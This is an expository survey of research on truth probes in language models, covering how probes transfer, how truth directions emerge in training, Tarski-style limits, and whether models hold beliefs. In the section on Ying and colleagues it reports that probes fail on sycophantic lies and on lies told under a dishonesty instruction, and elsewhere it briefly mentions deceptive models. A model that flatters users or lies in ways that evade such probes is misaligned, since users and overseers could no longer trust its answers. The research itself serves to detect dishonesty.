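Different kinds of probe gave similar results in the more capable models, so Bao and colleagues attribute earlier failures to the models rather than the probes. However, their threshold is low enough that an almost useless probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would pass. They also tested only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B this was around layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong and where we would expect a result near chance from the example. A later layer might have passed on all six topics. The study therefore shows that capable models have a consistent truth direction by the tested layer, but weaker models may develop one in later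 layers.

A control experiment by Bao and colleagues supports the view that training creates the direction. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, probes trained on statements about animals had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.58 on new ones, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. Probes trained on simple facts could also judge answers to exam and trivia questions. Keeping only the trivia answers that a probe accepted raised the share of correct ones from 55% to 64%, but discarded a fifth of all answers.

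### Harder statements and different instructions

Many of the statements in these experiments can be checked by recalling one fact. Poulis and colleagues kept the subject of cities and countries but made the statements harder to check. A probe worked well on statements that joined two facts with "and", but failed on statements that gave the number of cities in a list of five that are in a certain country. A probe trained on counting in lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The model can check a list of two without counting, by looking up both cities. Separability also declined with harder arithmetic. Sums with one operation became separable in later layers than facts did, and at layer 25 true and false equations with two or three operations were largely mixed together.

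These failures have two possible causes. The model may not have computed whether the statement is true by the time it reaches the full stop, in which case no probe there could detect it. Or the model may represent the result of a count differently from a memorized fact. The AUROC of 0.82 for five-city lists suggests that both contribute, because the result was partly available but not along the direction for shorter lists. Harder statements were also longer, and Poulis and colleagues could not rule out an effect of length.

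The best direction also depends on the prompt's instructions. When the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct, the best direction for simple facts was almost perpendicular to the one found without the question, and in some layers probes trained in one setting worked much worse in the other. But the question could also help probes transfer between tasks. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to facts about cities without the question, but had an average AUROC of 0.96 on those facts with it.

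### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with two labels must label every statement true or false, even statements about places that don't exist. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) added a third label, "neither", in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They tested 16 open models on three new data sets. Their method uses the representations of all of a statement's tokens and can leave the statement unclassified.

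Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that models have a separate third signal for statements that are neither true nor false, rather than placing them in the middle of a single scale from false to true. They also found that models do not represent truth and falsehood as exact opposites, so reversing a direction that identifies true statements does not necessarily give one that identifies false statements. Common probing methods did not give a reliable direction that transferred, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model directly.

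Samantha Dies and colleagues later tested how much a probe's boundary depends on the definition of truth. They trained probes to separate true statements from all others, then changed the labels of statements that are neither true nor false and counted how many classifications flipped. Relabelling statements about unfamiliar, invented things moved the boundary most, flipping up to 40% of classifications in the most sensitive subject area. Relabelling claims from well-known fiction moved it much less. This suggests that familiarity affects how a model represents a statement, so a truth probe can partly detect whether the things a statement mentions are familiar to the model.

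### General and domain-specific directions

A model may have a single direction that separates true from false statements of two kinds, even if a probe trained on one kind fails on the other. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a probe transferred much better when trained on more than 40 data sets, which they took as support for a universal hyperplane.

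In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that models have directions that separate true from false statements at every level of generality, from all kinds of truth to only one. They tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on statements that were true or false by definition, by observation, by logic or within a work of fiction, and on descriptions of ethical and unethical behaviour. Probes trained on any one of these five types also worked on the others.

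The same probes failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two kinds of lie:

- **Sycophantic lies.** The model first answered a science question alone. It then saw the question again with a biography of an expert user who preferred another answer, and switched to that answer.
- **Expectation-inverted lies.** The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Since a user would then expect false statements, Ying and colleagues counted true ones as lies.

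A probe trained on all the data did well everywhere, including on both kinds of lie. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists, but that training on one domain fails to find it.

This conclusion is too strong, because one probe can combine unrelated features. Suppose the model represents truth in one domain as (τ, 0) and in another as (0, τ). A probe trained on either domain fails in the other, but the sum of the two coordinates equals τ in both, so a general direction separates the statements perfectly even though the model has no shared truth feature. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be such a combination. Their direction also can't represent factual truth alone, because it has to classify a true statement as honest in most contexts and as a lie when the prompt calls for dishonesty.

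The sycophancy result depends on what counts as a lie. A model that changes its answer after hearing from an expert may have revised its estimate of which answer is correct, in which case a truth probe should not classify the new answer as a lie. Training the models as assistants made the failure worse. On sycophantic lies, probes for the other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 in both the 8B and 70B Llama models before this training, and 0.59 and 0.62 respectively after it. Ying and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why assistants are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether the change in geometry causes the change in behaviour.

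They could predict almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98) from a measure of its similarity to a probe trained on the test domain:

wₐᵀΣw_b / √(wₐᵀΣwₐ · w_bᵀΣw_b)

Here wₐ and w_b are the two probe directions and Σ is the covariance of the test data. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. The second probe is nearly perfect there, so any probe whose scores closely match its scores must also do well. The ordinary cosine predicted transfer much less well (R² = 0.56) because it also counts directions in which the data hardly vary. Poulis and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions with different instructions, but for the same reason, this is weaker evidence of a difference than the drop in transfer.

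Ying and colleagues tested which directions an 8B model uses by steering it on 1,024 factual questions and measuring the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Steering with domain-specific directions raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, and steering with the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, changing the ratio by about 5% and 7%. They are consistent with a general direction that a probe can read but the model doesn't use as a unit.

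### How training can produce a truth direction

Language models learn to predict text, and text contains many false statements, so it isn't obvious why they should learn to separate true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to claim that the Earth is flat. A model that registers whether the text so far is true can therefore predict the rest better.

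They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which events are labeled by whether they happened. Two events from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as they would be if the labels were independent. This is weak support, because the labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, and an article can truthfully report that something did not happen.

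The main evidence comes from an artificial language in which every text has four words: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. With many possible attributes, knowing which kind of text it is reading saves the model an average of

−ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the last word. This is 1 bit if half of the texts are true, and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

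A transformer with one attention layer and no feedforward block can use this as follows. In this description, all the learned strengths equal 1.

1. **Memorising.** When the layer reads "France", it writes a vector for the answer "Paris".
2. **Subtracting.** It also learns to subtract the vector for the subject "France". When it reads "Paris", it does the opposite, adding the subject "France" and subtracting the answer "Paris".
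3. **Cancelling.** After "France Paris", the contributions add up to zero. After "France Rome", four vectors remain: answer Paris − subject France + subject Italy − answer Rome. If they are perpendicular and have length 1, their sum has length 2.
4. **Normalising.** The model divides the whole vector by its length. Suppose the vector also has a constant component of 1. After a true statement the length is 1 and this component stays at 1. After a false one the length is √(1 + 4), so the component shrinks to 0.45, and a threshold of 0.7 separates the two cases.

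Before the last step, normalisation, no hyperplane can separate true statements from false ones. The false statements "Italy Paris" and "France Rome" leave exactly opposite vectors, so the midpoint between them is the point for a true statement, and the convex hulls of the two classes meet. Normalisation creates the truth direction by turning a difference in length into a difference in position. It also makes the model predict "Tokyo" more confidently after a true statement than after a false one, because dividing by a smaller length enlarges the scores for the next word.

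Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all of such a model's parameters on a language with 512 subjects and 99% true texts. The model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches. True and false texts abruptly became linearly separable much later, at around batch 7,500. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised answer when the first statement was false. Probes could separate true from false texts only after the normalisation, as the mechanism predicts. The simplified theory also predicts that the direction appears when every training text is true, but it did not appear when all the parameters were trained.

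Small transformers trained on English sentences about a single relation, such as where people work, went through the same two phases. In Llama-3-8B, an ordinary model, the correct last word of a statement was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Pushing the representations towards the average for true statements tended to raise that probability again. These results fit the hypothesis about neighbouring statements, but they don't show that Llama computes truth by cancellation. Ravfogel and colleagues say the mechanism is probably one of several, and they have not tested whether the same direction works across relations.

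### What else the directions could represent

These directions might track truth, but they might also track how probable the text is, which answer fits the context, or what people commonly believe.

Text probability is the weakest alternative explanation for these results, because probes for likely text fail on negated statements while good truth probes still work. A related property, the association between a subject and its attribute, does explain the probes from early layers whose true and false labels swap when a statement is negated with "not".

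Context clearly has some influence on the probes' outputs. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2025) tested probes on statements that followed related sentences. The outputs shifted with this context, as they should when a premise supports or contradicts the statement, but they often shifted with irrelevant context too. The failures on expectation-inverted lies also suggest that context matters. Because the labels are reversed there, a probe for literal truth should have had an AUROC near 0 and a probe for honesty should have been near 1, but the actual value was about 0.55. On the other hand, Bao and colleagues put worked examples with wrong answers before exam questions, and their probes classified the final answer almost as well as after correct examples. A few false examples therefore don't make the probe treat false answers as true, although an instruction to be dishonest can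 disrupt it.

The hardest alternative to exclude is that models represent whether a statement is commonly believed rather than whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark chose uncontroversial statements, so the true statements in their data are also the ones people believe, and Bao and colleagues accept that their probes probably capture an overlap of truth and common belief. The mechanism that Ravfogel and colleagues describe would produce a direction for whatever the training text usually says, since the "true" attribute in their artificial language is the most frequent one. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need false statements that the training text mostly presents as true, and a model that can work out from other knowledge that they are false.

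## Whether any classifier of internal states could capture truth

Even a probe that tracked truth rather than common belief would get some sentences wrong, because English can describe the probe, and some English sentences make claims about the label the probe gives them.

### A sentence about its own score

The liar paradox concerns the sentence "This sentence is not true". If it is true, then it is not true, and if it is not true, then it is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox*, medieval logicians such as Buridan already studied the puzzle extensively. In July 2026, Abel Jansma, in *Truth is not a direction*, turned it against truth probes. His argument needs four premises:

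1. The probe labels every sentence TRUE or FALSE.
2. A perfect probe labels a sentence TRUE exactly when the sentence is true.
3. English can refer to the probe and its outputs, so it contains this sentence, D: "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."
4. D is true exactly when the probe labels it FALSE.

By the second premise, a perfect probe would label D TRUE exactly when D is true. By the fourth, it would therefore label D TRUE exactly when it labelled D FALSE. This is impossible, so no probe is perfect.

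If an actual probe labels D FALSE, then D is true, and if it labels D TRUE, then D is false. Either way the probe is wrong, but there is no paradox, because D has an ordinary truth value that anyone can find by running the probe. A second probe can label D correctly, but it will mislabel the corresponding sentence about itself. The argument therefore proves that every probe makes at least one mistake, but not that any probe makes many.

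In a small experiment, Jansma also trained a probe for the language model Qwen3.5-4B on 120 sentences, and it classified 94% of 36 other sentences correctly. All its mistakes were on sentences about arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five". Its scores on sentences like D were erratic. Self-reference alone does not explain this, since the probe correctly classified "This sentence is written in English". But the erratic scores add little to the argument, because a probe is wrong about D whichever label it gives.

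### Tarski's theorem

The argument is a version of a theorem that Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s. It concerns the language of arithmetic, which can talk about whole numbers, addition and multiplication. If we give each sentence φ of this language a code number ⌜φ⌝, sentences about numbers can also be about sentences. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) states the theorem as follows: no formula True(x) in the language of arithmetic satisfies

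True(⌜φ⌝) holds ⟺ φ is true

for every sentence φ of that language.

The proof constructs a sentence that refers to itself without using the word "this". Let sub(n) be the code of the sentence formed by taking the formula with code n and replacing its variable with the number n. Arithmetic can define this operation. For any formula F(x), let g be the code of F(sub(x)). Then sub(g) is the code of the sentence F(sub(g)), so that sentence is true exactly when F holds of its own code. If F(x) is "not True(x)", the sentence is true exactly when True does not hold of its code, which contradicts the formula above.

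The theorem applies to a probe because a network only performs arithmetic on finite-precision numbers, and a formula can therefore describe what the probe does to any coded sentence. This means that some sentence purely about whole numbers is true exactly when the probe labels it FALSE. That sentence would have to specify the network's billions of weights, so it would almost certainly be too long for the model to process. D is short only because it refers to the probe in English as "the truth probe".

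Jansma notes that this argument also applies to nonlinear classifiers, and it applies to people and books too. If Anna has to answer "true" or "false" to the sentence "Anna will answer 'false' to this sentence", she will be wrong whatever she answers, but we wouldn't conclude that she has no concept of truth. A reference book that listed every sentence as true or false would have the same problem with the sentence "This book lists this sentence as false". So the only reason truth is not a direction is that it is not any definable function of a model's internal states, and this limit is not specific to linear separability.

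Jansma argued against such an ambitious idea because many people already treat AI systems as the final authority on what is true, and because some researchers believe that all models are converging on one representation of the real world. His argument refutes the idea that a good enough model would develop a direction for the truth of every English sentence. He still expects probes to help detect misaligned behaviour, and points out that Tarski's theorem has not seriously held back mathematics.

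### Ways out of the paradox

The simplest solution is to restrict the language. If a probe only has to classify sentences about subjects like cities and chemistry, the argument doesn't apply, because none of them mentions the probe. But the restriction also excludes useful claims about the probe's own reliability, and it is hard to enforce by checking the wording, because whether a sentence refers to itself can depend on where it is written. For example, "The probe labels the last sentence on the whiteboard FALSE" is harmless unless it is itself the last sentence on the whiteboard.

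Tarski's solution was a hierarchy of languages. The lowest language describes the world and has no word for truth. The next has a word for truth that applies only to sentences of the lowest, and so on up. With probes, the first would classify sentences about the world, and the second would also classify sentences about the first probe's labels. The liar argument doesn't rule out a perfect probe at each level, but no single probe covers all the levels. Ordinary sentences also don't have a fixed level. If Ann says that most of what Bob says is false, and Bob says the same about Ann, each statement would have to be one level above the other.

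In 1975, Saul Kripke showed how a language can contain its own truth predicate if some sentences are left undecided. Every sentence starts undecided. We first apply the predicate to sentences that are true without it, such as "Snow is white". This makes "'Snow is white' is true" a true sentence, so we apply the predicate to that as well, and continue until no more sentences can be decided. The liar sentence stays undecided because its truth depends only on itself. This solution gives up the principle that every sentence is true or false. It also means that "The liar sentence is not true" is not a true sentence of the language, although it seems correct.

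If a probe can decline to answer and declines to label D, then D is false, because the probe didn't label it FALSE. Such a probe could be right whenever it answers, but it could not classify every sentence that has a truth value. Giving D a third label meaning "neither true nor false" would be wrong, because D would still be false.

In *Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic*, Ford (2026) also gives up the principle that every sentence is true or false. He built a system of arithmetic that defines a truth predicate for its own full language, and checked the construction by computer. Tarski's theorem doesn't rule this out because it concerns classical logic. But the system ties the meaning of "for every number" to its own search for proofs, so the predicate doesn't define arithmetical truth in the usual sense.

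Jansma considers truth values between 0 and 1. If the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true," has the value x, it should also have the value 1 − x, because it negates the claim that it is true. So x = 1 − x, and x = ½. A consistent value also exists whenever the value a sentence should have is a continuous function f of the value it does have. The difference f(x) − x is at least 0 when x is 0 and at most 0 when x is 1, so it equals 0 for some x from 0 to 1.

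Graded truth can't give a consistent score to a sentence whose value jumps as its score changes. "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5" should score 1 if its score is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so no score is correct. Graded truth therefore avoids the paradox only by banning exact claims about scores. D is such a claim if the probe labels every sentence scoring below 0.5 as FALSE. Jansma points out that having outputs between 0 and 1 isn't enough to make a logistic probe follow the rules of graded truth. A probe score of 0.5 usually indicates uncertainty about whether a sentence is true, not that the sentence is paradoxical.

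### The limit from computability

Computability theory sets another limit, which also covers sentences that don't refer to any probe. No algorithm can decide, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it is true. Arithmetic can describe the steps of any algorithm, so an algorithm that decided truth would give a definition of arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

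A network with fixed weights and finite precision is an algorithm, and it is still one with a probe attached. So no probe, at any layer of any such network, can separate all the true sentences of arithmetic from all the false ones. Generating intermediate tokens greatly extends what a transformer can compute, but it doesn't remove this limit, because the process is still an algorithm. If human reasoning follows an algorithm, people have the same limit.

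No test could reveal this limit directly, because every test uses a finite number of sentences, and a hyperplane in a wide enough layer can separate any finite sample. For any given length, some network classifies all arithmetic sentences up to that length correctly, since it could store the answers in an enormous table. But no single algorithm can construct these networks for all lengths.

Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that an algorithm can decide every sentence about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication. Claims about the product of specific numbers are also decidable, because we can calculate the answer. Undecidability therefore doesn't explain why Jansma's probe was wrong about five times seven.

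### When a truth direction would count as a belief

Beliefs can be false, so a model could have beliefs even if it were wrong about D and about many sentences of arithmetic. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for treating an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

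Researchers look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring beliefs don't suit language models. An economist can pay someone 1 − (1 − x)² dollars for a forecast of x if the event happens, and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has probability p expects to earn the most by honestly answering x = p. A language model can't receive the money and may not care about it, but researchers can read and change its internal states much more easily than a person's.

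Accuracy means that the beliefs we read from the model are mostly true on subjects it should know about, since otherwise they couldn't help explain why the model performs well. Truth directions meet this condition well for simple facts. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four conditions in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* and found strong accuracy in large models. But accuracy alone can't distinguish truth from common belief when all the statements are uncontroversial. Levinstein and Herrmann add that if some labels are wrong, a probe for common belief may score higher than a probe for truth.

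To be coherent, a representation has to give consistent answers to related sentences. If the model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same answer as "The dog is to the left of the cup". The method should also work on combinations of sentences with "and" or "or". Probes whose labels swap under negation fail this condition, as do probes whose outputs shift with irrelevant context. Mendozza and Søgaard found moderate coherence. Even perfect coherence would not identify truth, because for any property P of a sentence x,

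Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

The rules of probability therefore hold for "true and commonly believed" as well as they do for "true".

Uniformity requires the same method of reading beliefs to work across subjects. If truth lay along one direction for cities and the opposite direction for numbers, the representation would fail this requirement. Ying and colleagues found that probes for several kinds of truth transferred to one another but not to sycophantic lies. Mendozza and Søgaard found consistent directions across subjects by training on diverse data, though such a probe may only combine separate features. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that better methods could change what counts as uniform. They would also count a representation as uniform if a theory could predict that beliefs about more complex sentences appear in later layers, even if no single direction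 worked for all beliefs.

The condition of use requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief. In Levinstein and Herrmann's example, a person whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market can forecast it accurately by reversing his predictions. Those forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he buys stocks according to his own predictions. A probe could likewise extract accurate labels that the model doesn't use to make decisions.

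Mendozza and Søgaard report that steering along their probes' directions reliably changed what models did, but the importance of this result depends on which behaviours changed. If an intervention only makes a model write TRUE instead of FALSE after a statement, the direction could control only the choice of label. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a more demanding test, in which we ask the model what to take for a walk in the rain and push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the direction represents belief, the model might recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella. Such tests are difficult to design because the effect of a belief depends on the model's other beliefs and its goals. For example, a model that tries to deceive us needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest one does, but will use them differently.

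### Evidence from behaviour

Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs in a language model, but newer results are more encouraging. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three settings. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player was the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher average. For each case, the models answered 16 prompts asking for probabilities, decisions or bets.

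Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers. For yes-or-no decisions, their model is

logit Pr(yes) = a + b · logit(z)

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), and each prompt has its own a and b. This restriction is important, because a single real number could encode any behaviour at all if its relation to the answers were complicated enough. They estimated z from a model's probability judgements and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse.

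For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Less capable models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. The best models also responded similarly to equivalent instructions, such as "act when the probability exceeds one third" and "treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm".

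This is good evidence that capable models behave coherently enough for the word "belief" to be useful. It doesn't show where in the network z is, or whether a linear probe could read it. It also concerns the probability of one event at a time, so it doesn't support a general direction for truth. The estimated beliefs changed while the models reasoned, so ascribing one fixed belief to a model can be misleading.

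### Whether text-trained models represent the world

Sceptics argue that a model trained on text can learn only what people say, not what is true. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which combine pieces of text by probability, without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model contains knowledge only in the sense that an encyclopaedia does, because all it does is predict which words follow others. If this is right, a truth direction would represent what people tend to assert.

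*How LLMs Might Think* (2026) discusses a different argument, from Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Zhang, that language models don't think. Its first premise is that if language models think, they are rational. But their starting beliefs would be about patterns of tokens, and such beliefs don't support conclusions about the world, so their inferences would be irrational. *How LLMs Might Think* rejects the first premise. A teacher who notices a student's bad inference concludes that the student reasoned badly, but still takes the student to have made an inference. This reply leaves open whether the model's beliefs are about tokens or about the world.

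Herrmann and Levinstein reply to the sceptics that a system's goal doesn't determine how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but people still track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. Representing the world could similarly help a model predict text. This argument shows that such representations are possible, but only experiments can show whether they exist.

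Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that language models have internal representations of the world. They consider several philosophical theories of representation, which require internal states to carry information about the world, influence behaviour, support reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, or result from a process of selection, and conclude that language models meet all of these requirements. An experiment with colours illustrates the requirement about structure. After seeing examples that paired numerical codes with names for shades of red, GPT-3, which had been trained only on text, could match codes to names for shades of blue. It could still do this when the researchers rotated the colour codes, so it wasn't only recalling pairs from its training data.

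The sceptic may reply that no cat has ever affected a text-only model. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the model's internal states. Representation also doesn't require the object to cause the state. A fall in air pressure causes both a storm and a barometer's reading, so the barometer can indicate a coming storm that didn't cause its reading. The objection also applies less to models that process images as well as text.

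Probes provide evidence against the narrower claim that models track only which token comes next. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave ordinary language models long sequences of symbols from 40 artificial processes with hidden states. An ideal observer would keep a probability for each hidden state and update it after every symbol. Suppose a process is in state A or B. Both states produce heads or tails next with equal probability, but A then leads to a run of heads and B to a run of tails. An observer who tracked only the probabilities of the next symbol could not tell A from B.

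Linear probes recovered the ideal observer's probabilities from the models' residual streams. Across the 40 processes, the amount of information they recovered beyond the next-token probabilities matched the theory's predictions, including where the theory predicted none. So models can represent the hidden process behind a text. The sceptic can still object that these hidden states matter only for predicting later symbols, whereas the truth of a sentence about cats depends on facts about cats.

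Beliefs also have to guide action, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether a language model's beliefs reliably do. Coding agents follow long plans, but users set their goals, and small changes in a prompt can change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious problem for ascribing beliefs and desires to models. One possible answer is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Smolin and Wilder also found that differences in wording had much less effect on the most capable models, which makes the problem look smaller.

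The dispute is partly about how demanding the definition of "belief" should be. Shanahan means belief "in its fullest sense", which requires the ability to distinguish truth from falsehood. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends ascribing less demanding kinds of belief, which philosophers can define by what a state represents and does. A system that meets such a definition really has that kind of belief, even if it lacks the experience that accompanies belief in people. On this view, Jansma's argument does not rule out a belief direction, because nobody judges every sentence correctly.
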